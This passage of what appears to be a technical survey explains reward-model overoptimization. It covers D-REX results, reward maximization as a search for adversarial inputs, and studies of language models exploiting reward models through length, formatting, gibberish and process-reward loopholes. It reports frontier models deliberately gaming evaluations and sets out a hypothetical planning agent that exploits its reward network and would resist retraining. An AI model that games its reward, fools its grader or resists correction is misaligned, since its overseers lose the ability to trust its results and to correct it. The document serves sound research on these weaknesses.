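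The proposition shows only that such tasks exist. A second result applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features. Each ranked pair of trajectories rules out some of the possible weights, and if the pairs cut the space of weights at random, seven are enough to rule out 99% of it. Pairs of trajectories with different amounts of noise don't cut the space at random, so real rankings may rule out much less.

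To test D-REX, Brown and colleagues trained policies on the learned reward for 1 million steps on the robots and 50 million frames on the games. These are the true returns:

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 14 | -9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 |
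| Seaquest | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 |

The policy beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong, where training on a constant reward of 1 per step worked at least as well as training on the learned reward. The Q*bert score comes from a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. For each task, the researchers trained three policies and reported the one with the best true return. The table therefore would not show whether the learned reward led one or two of the policies to perform badly, and someone without access to the true reward could not select the best policy this way.

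The demonstrations were also weak, because they came from partly trained agents. In Seaquest they averaged 524 points, while the human player in Ibarz and colleagues' recordings averaged about 74,000. D-REX therefore continued a trend from poor play to somewhat better play, and the results do not show how far the trend would hold.

To test the reward networks themselves, the researchers took policies that had trained on the true reward for longer than the demonstrators and compared the learned and true returns of their trajectories. The two correlated fairly strongly in most tasks, which is direct evidence of useful extrapolation. But because these policies were trained on the true reward, their trajectories were not selected for high learned reward, and that selection is what would expose the network's largest overestimates.

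The range of the training data may explain why new agents could learn from these rewards. The noisy trajectories ranged from almost random behavior to the level of the demonstrations, so an untrained agent started in states that the data covered. The expert-heavy datasets in HalfCheetah lacked such states. No experiment cited here varies only this range.

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees a better-than-demonstrator policy when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features with suitably bounded weights. The demonstrations must fall short of the best possible return by more than

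$$\epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the features of the states that the new policy visits differ from those of the best policy, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest error of 0.01 adds 2 to the required shortfall, and an error of 1 in a single state adds 200. Because the maximum includes states that no demonstration covers, the data alone cannot show whether a reward network meets this condition.

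## Reward maximization as a search for adversarial inputs

One can view maximizing a learned reward as a search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs on which a neural network gives a badly wrong output. An attacker searches for them on purpose, often by changing an input so that the output rises. The agents that trained on frozen rewards in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye found behavior whose reward the network overestimated, although nobody had told them to look for the network's mistakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function, because the system gains from any flaw in how people specified the reward.

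### Two maximization problems

An attacker who can choose any input $x$ from a set $X$ solves

$$\max_{x \in X} \hat r(x)$$

A policy cannot choose inputs directly. It chooses actions, and these determine how often it visits each state. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. Multiplying the learned return $\hat G(\pi)$ by $1-\gamma$ turns it into an average reward per step, so

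$$(1-\gamma)\,\hat G(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\hat r(s) \;\le\; \max_{s\ \text{reachable}} \hat r(s) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} \hat r(x)$$

An agent's discounted average reward is at most the highest reward among the states it can reach, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The gap is small if the agent can stay in the best state and either gets there quickly or has a discount factor close to 1. The highest reward the agent can reach is at most the highest reward an attacker could find by giving the network any input, because the agent can reach only some of those inputs.

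A language model that answers a single prompt can produce any response up to the maximum length, and its policy can give one response a probability of nearly 100%. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the policy that maximizes reward therefore always produces the response an attacker would choose, which is the one the reward network scores highest.

An input with a high learned reward is not necessarily adversarial, since the state with the highest learned reward may really be the best one. Describing reward maximization as a search for adversarial inputs therefore also requires the claim that the network is badly wrong at its maximum. Selecting the state with the highest learned reward makes some overestimation likely, but part of that state's advantage over others can still be real. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model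 has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization will reach.

Some attacks on reward networks work by training a policy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to write responses that the attacked network scores highly. The training objective also favors responses about which the reward networks are uncertain, which pushes the policy away from text like their training data. Ordinary policy training has no uncertainty term, so the policy moves away from that data only where the learned reward is higher.

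### Gradients, reachable inputs, search and distance

**Gradients.** The best-known attacks on image classifiers compute how the output changes with each pixel and move every pixel in the direction that raises it. Most reinforcement learning never uses this gradient. For a policy with parameters $\theta$ that produces a response $y$, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\hat r(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\hat r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

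which needs only the value of $\hat r(y)$. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls this kind of query access "gray box". A black-box attacker knows only roughly how the evaluation works, and a white-box attacker has the network's weights and code.

An agent can search for adversarial inputs by querying the reward network instead of using its gradients, though this can take many queries. The reward network in Michaud and colleagues' grid task takes two 11-by-11 images, or 242 numbers, so 243 queries are enough to estimate its gradient at one input by changing one number at a time. Larger inputs need more queries, but an agent that trains for 50 million steps queries the network 50 million times. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that a policy given only the reward value learned to write gibberish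 that a reward model scored above answers from GPT-5.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists adversarial inputs as one possible source of reward gaming, in which an agent exploits an incorrectly specified reward. It adds that most attackers can simply synthesize an input, while an agent has to bring it about in its environment.

The task with positions from 0 to 10 shows how much this can matter. The true reward peaks at 3, and a network trained on positions from 0 to 2 continues the line it saw there. Suppose a wall stops the agent at some point:

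| Farthest reachable position | Learned reward there | True reward there | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | -4 | 14 |

The agent always goes to the wall. An attacker who can input any position finds the overestimate of 14 wherever the wall is. Staying at the edge of the data would earn the agent a true reward of 2, so the network's extrapolation helps when the wall is at 3, does no harm when it is at 4, and lowers the true reward only when the wall is farther away.

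Suppose an exploit requires a particular sequence of 20 actions, with four possible actions at each step. A random policy produces this sequence about once in a trillion attempts, so it has about a 0.005% chance of finding the exploit in 50 million attempts. But if the learned reward rises a little after each correct action, the agent can find the actions one by one, in about 80 attempts on average. How easily training finds an overestimated state therefore depends on the learned reward of the states leading to it as well as the size of the error.

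**Distance.** Many attacks on images allow only changes too small for people to notice. Policy training has no such limit by default. Developers of language models often add a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, and the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose ordinary responses have a learned reward of 0, and one adversarial response has a learned reward of 10 and a starting probability of $10^{-20}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy produces the adversarial response about five times in a trillion. With $\beta = 0.2$, it does so 98% of the time. A training run that samples 50 million responses would almost certainly never see this response in either case, unless similar responses with a higher probability led the policy toward it. Even when the optimum of the training objective is an adversarial input, the trained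 policy may be nowhere near it.

The penalty also penalizes responses for being improbable, whereas a limit on changes to an image restricts how much the image can change. A response can be improbable even if it differs from a common one by a single strange word.

### Errors near the data and far from it

Small changes to a network's inputs can add up to a large change in its output. Suppose a reward network computes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the output adds 5 to the reward. If the directions are random, the reward typically changes by only 0.05. Testing with random noise would therefore miss an error that a deliberate search finds immediately.

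If a perturbation raises a state's learned reward but hardly changes its true reward, the error has limited consequences. Suppose the true rewards of the states in the data range from 0 to 5 and the network predicts them correctly. The agent can perturb a state with a true reward of 1 so that its learned reward rises to 6, and then choose it over an unperturbed state with a true reward of 5. The agent loses about 4 in true reward, and it could never lose more than about 5 while staying this close to the data. Far from the data, the loss has no such limit, because the true reward may be lower than that of any state in the data.

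Exploiting the two kinds of error also requires different abilities. A robot can exploit a line that continues in the wrong direction just by continuing to move, but to exploit the weighted sum it would have to control the brightness of thousands of pixels separately, which it can hardly do by moving its arm. A robot that can draw on a screen in front of its camera could exploit both kinds of error.

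Research on adversarial attacks has focused on small perturbations, and its results may not apply to distant inputs. The FAR.AI essay describes DensePure, a defense that guarantees correct classification for perturbations up to a given size. Tripling that size reduced the share of photographs with a guarantee from 77.8% to 54.6%, although people still couldn't see the changes. The essay reports no known effective defense, outside toy settings, against attacks that can change the input by any amount. A reward network could resist every small perturbation and still assign a very high reward to a state unlike anything in its training data.

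### Agents that plan against the reward network

An agent that learns by trial and error has to produce an exploit before it can earn reward for it, but an agent that can predict the results of its actions may find exploits without trying them first. Suppose human judgments are perfect but too expensive to collect at every step, so a reward network replaces them, and the agent tries to maximize the network's output. If the agent could read the network's weights, it could run gradient descent on the input to find states with an extremely high learned reward, then look for actions that lead there. An agent that is very good at maximizing the network's output will find a way to reach such states, whether by this method or another.

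Researchers who study image classifiers run a similar search. They adjust the pixels of an image until the classifier's output for "dog" is as high as possible, and the result is not a picture of a dog. One reason is the number of possible images. A function picked at random from all those that fit the training photographs would probably give some strange image a higher output than any photograph of a dog. Trained networks are not random functions, and the optimized image does look more like a Dalmatian than white noise does. But a reward network is safe under this much optimization only if the reachable state with the highest output is one that people want.

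Retraining the network on new labels may come too late. In the Atari experiments, new labels could correct an exploit because nothing irreversible happened before they arrived. If a planning agent works out an exploit without trying it, people first see the exploit when the agent acts on it, and that first attempt could be disastrous. An agent that aims for the current network's output also has a reason to prevent retraining, since an update would lower the reward for its plan.

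This argument does not show how bad the outcome would be. If the state with the highest learned reward is close to one that people want, the loss may be small. The argument also assumes that the agent can bring about the states it finds, whereas a person optimizing a dog image can set the pixels directly.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed making the reward function an agent that also searches, looking for situations that the learning system rates highly but people rate poorly. This works only if the reward agent is, in some sense, more powerful than the agent it checks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It uses one policy to search a frozen reward model for weaknesses and trains a second model to recognize the resulting responses from the reward model's internal representations.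 The second model learns only from exploits that the first policy finds, so a stronger policy may still find others.

Some failures involve no adversarial input. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and a network that then detects no visible mess is correct. An agent can also bypass the network by overwriting the stored reward. For this reason, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that resistance to adversarial inputs would solve only part of the problem.

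### Limited search, fresh labels and better models

If people keep labeling the current policy's behavior, a reward network that is easy to fool needs more labels but does not necessarily lead to a bad policy.

The number of labels could become very large, though. Suppose an exploit has 20 details, each with two possible forms. If the network learns from each label which detail was wrong, 20 labels may be enough, but if it learns only to reject the exact variant it was shown, it needs about a million. The FAR.AI essay warns that a system may exploit its reward model faster than people can correct it. After each exploit, developers could return the policy to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training with the corrected reward, so that the final policy keeps nothing it learned from the mistake. This takes more computation, and people still have to notice the exploit.

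Agents may also be getting better at finding exploits without much sampling. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems mostly found exploits by accident, and these were either simple or slow to learn. Recent language models often reason about how developers evaluate them and deliberately take unwanted actions to score well. This weakens the objection that training samples too little behavior to find exploits. It is less clear that such reasoning would reveal the errors of a particular reward network, because the rules of a test are much easier to reason about than the effects of millions of weights.

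More capable reward networks might be robust enough without special measures. The FAR.AI essay notes that pretraining makes image classifiers more robust, but it questions whether capability is sufficient. In 2022, the same researchers trained a policy to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. The policy won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The attack still worked when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move, and it transferred to two other strong programs.

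KataGo chooses moves and is not a reward network, and the researchers trained their policy specifically to beat it. But KataGo was fixed and could not learn from its losses, much as a frozen reward does not change while an agent optimizes it. The experiment shows that a system can perform very well on average and still have weaknesses that a much smaller search can find. It doesn't show how common such weaknesses are in reward networks, or whether an agent could reach them in its environment.

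### Whether the agent has to aim for the network's output

The planning argument assumes an agent that aims for a high output from the network. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that developers do not need such an agent. It calls robust grading, the attempt to build a scoring procedure that an agent can't exploit, "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

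The essay describes an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person would expect from its plan. This agent gains from any plan that misleads the person into expecting too many diamonds. An agent that wants diamonds gains nothing from misleading the person, because that produces no diamonds. It can still misjudge a plan by accident, but it has no reason to look for plans that it will misjudge.

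A reward network could then be used only to shape the agent during training. It would have to be accurate on the states the agent visits during training, which is a much weaker requirement than being accurate on every state a planner could consider.

Errors on the visited states can still do lasting damage. If the network gives a high reward when the agent holds a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, training may produce an agent that seeks pictures of diamonds. That agent would pursue pictures as effectively as the intended agent pursues diamonds, without fooling any grader. Considering only a few plans is not a safeguard either, because the process that generates a capable agent's plans has already selected them for some goal.

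A grader can have errors and still work, as long as the agent it grades cannot find them. It may be able to examine the agent's reasoning as well as the finished plan. It is an open question whether building such a grader is easier than giving an agent exactly the right goal, and the answer probably depends on how large the remaining error is in each case.

The relearning experiments limit how far this objection applies to ordinary reinforcement learning. The Atari agents learned only from states they visited, and their training didn't require them to have the network's output as a goal. They still exploited the frozen reward, because training updates made behavior with a high learned reward more likely. An agent with the right goal might avoid plans that fool the network, but training on the network's mistakes may prevent an agent from acquiring that goal.

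### When training amounts to an attack

Policy training is equivalent to an unrestricted attack if the agent can produce any input and stay there, the reward is frozen, no penalty constrains the policy, and the optimizer finds the maximum. A language model trained on one prompt without a penalty meets the first three conditions, but its optimizer may not find the maximum.

McKinney and colleagues nearly met the last condition in their two-room grid by computing the policies directly. The agent could walk to any cell but could not give the reward network arbitrary inputs, so training was almost an adversarial search over the reachable states.

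If the agent can reach only some inputs, a direct attack gives an upper bound on the damage. To be exact, a policy's average overestimate cannot exceed the largest overestimate over all inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\hat r - r\right] \le \max_{x \in X}\left(\hat r(x) - r(x)\right)$$

An attack that maximizes $\hat r$ alone may not find the largest error, because a state with a slightly lower learned reward may have a much lower true reward. The bound also leaves out states that the agent wrongly avoids because $\hat r$ underestimates their reward.

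In Michaud and colleagues' grid task, the overestimate of about 1 on images with the goal erased did no harm, because the agent had no way to erase a goal. With the goal-deleting object in the environment, the damage could reach the bound.

Researchers can find out which limit protects a policy by running a direct attack on reachable inputs only. If this attack finds no bad state with a high learned reward, the environment provides the protection, and a stronger optimizer would not remove it. If the attack finds such states but ordinary training does not, the policy is safe only because its search is weak. Other observations also help to tell a complete search from a limited one:

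| Observation on a frozen reward | If training already works like a full attack on reachable inputs | If limited search protects the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest learned reward after long training | Close to what a direct attack finds | Well below what a direct attack finds |
| Effect of giving the optimizer the network's gradients | Small | Possibly large |
| Effect of a more capable agent | Small | Higher learned reward, possibly with lower true reward |

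*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests whether standard reinforcement learning finds weaknesses in process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, even when nobody instructs it to attack them. The paper first attacks two such models directly, then uses each one to train a small language model on competition mathematics problems. It tracks both the learned reward and the share of correct final answers. A rise in reward without a matching rise in accuracy would indicate that training had found weaknesses in the reward model.

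## What optimization finds in reward models for language

A search for text that a reward model scores highly may find fluent answers that resemble the training data but deserve a lower score, or it may find strings unlike anything that annotators compared. The best-known measurements, from 2022, mostly concern fluent answers.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring how the true reward changes during optimization requires a true reward for every response tested, and human judgments are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion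 parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning, in most runs without the usual penalty on distance from the starting policy. For both, they measured how far the resulting policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n this is

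$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.4 for 10 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the starting policy's average score set to zero, these curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, but in both, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ determines how soon the gain disappears. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the highest gain. The gain falls to zero at twice the peak's distance, or four times its KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

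Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or decline. We therefore can't use KL divergence to judge which of two methods has optimized harder. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

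### Why the gold score falls

Selection among noisy estimates explains why the proxy score is too high, but not why the gold score falls. If gold scores and errors were normally distributed and independent of each other, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score on average, though by less. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops improving the answers.

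Responses outside the reward model's training data can still resemble the responses in it. In best-of-n, the starting policy writes every candidate, and the training comparisons also consisted of a policy's responses to prompts. The highest-scoring of 60,000 responses is rare, but it is still the kind of text that this policy writes. The best-of-n decline is therefore evidence that the reward model makes errors in regions its training data covers thinly. Reinforcement learning can move farther from that data because it changes the policy that writes the responses.

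The paper lists the responses that a small proxy chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answers in this table are paraphrased:

| Number of responses | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling text about mussels and clams | -0.19 | -0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | -0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | -0.34 |
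| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With more search, the selected answer changed from the right one to a tornado. Scores for a single question vary erratically, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The table also shows a weakness in the method, because the gold reward model wrongly scores the pothole above the sponge, and such errors count as truth in this experiment. If the gold model and the proxies share some errors, the measured decline will be smaller than the decline in how well answers match what people want.

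### How much more data helps

Larger proxies were more robust. As their size grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The effect of data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repetition did not help either: a proxy that saw 2,000 comparisons four times had a validation loss of 0.684, while one that saw 8,000 comparisons once reached 0.655. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

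Gao and colleagues found little evidence that a more capable policy exploits a proxy faster. Their policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were GPT-3 models. The researchers warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

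The fitted curve also gives a rough estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and train a new proxy before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k$$

Four rounds instead of one would add about $1.4\,\beta d$. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and it cannot hold for very many rounds because it implies unlimited gains.

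Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address the missing rule for data. In their mathematical model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a share $p$ of all responses suitable. After $M$ comparisons, a policy whose KL divergence from a starting policy that ignores reward is at most $K$ can gain at most

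$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit arises because moving a policy by $K$ can raise the mean of a normally distributed reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however much information the policy has about the reward. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. Any other response has only average reward in expectation, so the policy can do no better than the best suitable response that people compared. With $p = 1$, raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The practical advice is to let $K$ grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$ and no faster.

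This model also contains a reward function that nobody can overoptimize. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues score each response by its expected true reward given all the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared gets the average. The expected score equals the expected true reward for any policy that relies only on the comparisons and the prompt. Optimizing this score further may stop helping, but it cannot lower the expected true reward. A shortage of comparisons is therefore enough to explain a plateau, but a decline also requires a reward function that scores some responses higher than the comparisons justify, which a neural network can easily do when it generalizes.

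Their experiments repeat the gold-model method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, curves in $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variance, while a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3%. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better than $\log M$, but returns diminish sharply under both curves.

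All of these responses came from one fixed language model, so the experiments again concern ordinary text. They include neither human judgments nor a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues also cite later work that found the same rise and fall in the gold score when developers train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

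*Reward Under Attack* tests three process reward models, which score mathematical solutions step by step. Two are Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third is a Qwen model with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate the probability that a solution will succeed, and the solution's reward is the score of its last step. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and the solution's reward is its lowest step score. The rewards the paper reports for the two families are not directly comparable.

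The first level involves no optimization. A language model edited existing solutions, and the researchers measured how the rewards of the two 7-billion-parameter models changed. Rephrasing, reordering or changing the wordiness of a solution lowered its reward by at most 0.04 on average, which is what one would want. Real errors should lower the reward a lot, but the effect was uneven. An inserted false assumption lowered Qwen's reward by 0.78 on average and Skywork's by only 0.15. (For solutions paired with the wrong question, the paper's text and its table disagree about which model reacts more strongly.)

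At the second level, the researchers searched directly for additions that raise the reward of flawed solutions. At the third, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, using only the process reward.

| Result | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of flawed solutions to new problems, before and after the direct attack | 0.31, then 0.92 | 0.32, then 0.38 | 0.29, then 0.25 |
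| Reward during policy training | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | No run | 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Correct answers during policy training | 3–4% at best | No run | Fell to 0% |

The paper summarizes the last two rows as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. That is true of the Qwen run, but the paper's detailed results give a reward above 0.8 for the Skywork run. The attack results come from only eight solutions for the search and eight for the test on new problems. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model held up much better than the smaller one, possibly because of its size, but one pair of models is not enough to establish this.

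The direct attack on Qwen failed: it could only add text to a flawed solution, so the wrong step remained. Ordinary training still drove the reward to its maximum, because the policy could write anything and learned to output one sentence announcing a step-by-step solution and then stop. The attack therefore did not give an upper bound on the damage, which would require searching every input that the policy can produce.

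That sentence contains no mistake, so a model trained to find the first wrong step has arguably scored it correctly. The failure comes at least partly from using "no wrong step" as the measure of a good solution, and a more accurate error detector would not have helped.

With Skywork, the policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out what the reward model liked about them, the researchers had a language model rephrase the policy's solutions to new problems while keeping the mathematics. The original policy's mean reward was 0.246. Training raised it to 0.641, and rephrasing brought it down to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

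$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

*Reward Under Attack* attributes this 43% to style, but the reward model need not have a strong general preference for any style. Training selects wordings that happen to score well, so almost any rewording should lower the score, just as the highest of several estimates tends to fall when it is measured again. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either, because it can include mathematical content that looks convincing but is wrong.

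The 43% applies only to the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the small effect of rephrasing at the first level was measured on the 7-billion-parameter version. Because the models differ, these results don't prove that optimization made a reward model more sensitive to style, but they suggest why a test on ordinary solutions may not reveal what a policy will exploit.

Accuracy is near zero partly because AIME problems are hard for such a small language model, and even a perfect reward might not have taught it to solve many of them. The rise in reward without a comparable rise in correct answers is stronger evidence than the low accuracy.

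The Skywork run shows errors on readable mathematics, though the trained policy's solutions may differ from those in the reward model's training data. The Qwen run ended in a fluent sentence that is unusual only as a complete response. Only the direct attack at the second level searched for text that nobody would normally write.

### Low scores on average, extreme scores at the top

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* tests text much farther from the training data. A leading reward model gave random text an average reward of -3.42 and GPT-5's answers +17.48, but nonsense optimized for high reward averaged up to +43.78.

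On average, this reward model extrapolates cautiously. It gives low rewards to nearly all nonsense, so someone who tested it on random strings would conclude that it reliably scores nonsense low. For a given prompt, the highest and lowest of eight random texts differed in reward by about 1.8 on average. If the rewards are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.64, and the best of 30,000 random texts would score about -0.8, still far below a real answer. By that estimate, the optimized nonsense scores more than 70 standard deviations above the random average, so no practical amount of random testing would find it.

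A light-tailed distribution can also produce such an extreme. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{9{,}600}$ strings of the tested length, 2,048 tokens. The highest of that many independent draws from a normal distribution would be about 210 standard deviations above the mean. Similar strings do not have independent rewards, so this figure is not an estimate of the true maximum. But it shows why light tails in a sample, which Kwa and colleagues mostly found in reward models, offer little protection against an optimizer that can search the whole space.

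The tendency of networks to return to an average prediction on unfamiliar inputs likewise applies to typical ones, so it describes the random text well but does not describe the optimized nonsense at all. A second reward model in the same work ranked random text, real answers and optimized nonsense in the same order as the first, so the pattern is not specific to one network.

These failures occur far from the training data, in a search designed to leave natural language. The experiment does not show that ordinary training will find such strings. A policy that starts with fluent answers may never come near them, especially if the reward falls along the way.

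### Small changes to ordinary answers

Reward models also make mistakes much closer to their training data. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) started from RewardBench, a standard benchmark that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. They changed the texts in 28 ways that should leave the ranking intact. Some changes are common, such as paraphrases and typos, while others are odd but harmless, such as ten quotation marks around each response. Because both responses usually receive the same kind of change, a reward model can lower both scores without losing accuracy.

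All ten leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested became less accurate, and under some changes to the benchmark they did worse than guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%, apparently because the reward model had relied partly on the format. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate one lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

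Wu and colleagues designed these changes by hand, without optimizing them or adapting them to any particular reward model, and they expect a targeted search to do more damage. Their results therefore show errors on ordinary or slightly unusual text but provide little evidence about strings far from the training data.

A policy can exploit an error of this kind without producing stranger answers. If two versions of an answer have the same meaning but different rewards, training favors the one with the higher reward. At best, this wastes some optimization on wording. It becomes harmful if a wrong answer in a favored format can get a higher reward than a correct answer in another format, as in the mathematics pairs.

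Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a response $y$ with human score $r$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss is

$$\left(\hat r(x,y) - r\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,\tilde y)\right)^2$$

The second term needs no new human labels, because a language model writes the paraphrases. This table compares the result with standard training; each cell gives the accuracy on the original pairs, then on the changed ones:

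| Type of prompt | Standard training | With the paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, then 78.3% | 90.5%, then 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6%, then 54.1% | 66.4%, then 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, then 75.3% | 78.9%, then 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6%, then 65.9% | 84.9%, then 69.1% |

The new term lowered accuracy on the original pairs but raised it on the changed pairs, except for safety. It also helped against changes that have little to do with paraphrasing, so the reward model learned more than how to ignore paraphrases. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, a language model preferred the more robust model's choice in up to 59% of cases. The same language model had written the training paraphrases, so human judges would have provided better evidence. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used reWordBench to compare training methods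 on reward models built from Gemma and Qwen language models.

### Training on a reward model with known flaws

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list response length, text formatting, emojis and certain phrases among the features that policies exploit when the reward model stays frozen. They trained a Qwen language model with 3 billion parameters on a frozen reward and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares chat answers with those of a reference model. The Qwen model's win rate rose from 15.8% to 26.0%, while its answers became 43% longer. With a correction for length, the win rate rose from 15.5% to 21.9%, so the gain was more than a third smaller. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the correction reduced the gain from 7.6 to 5.5 percentage points.

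This bias occurs on ordinary text. It is not overoptimization in the strict sense, because the final policies still won more often than the models they started from.

Huang and colleagues also gave the reward model the policy's internal representations as input and updated part of the reward model during training. With these changes, the Llama model's win rate was 38.2%, compared with 30.2% with the frozen reward model, and its answers were shorter. The updates used no new human labels and instead treated the responses that the reward model scored highest as better and those it scored lowest as worse. The updated reward model was also more accurate (about 78% instead of 72%) on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated preference labels. The Llama model's improvement may therefore come from a generally better reward model rather than one that had learned to resist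 a particular exploit.

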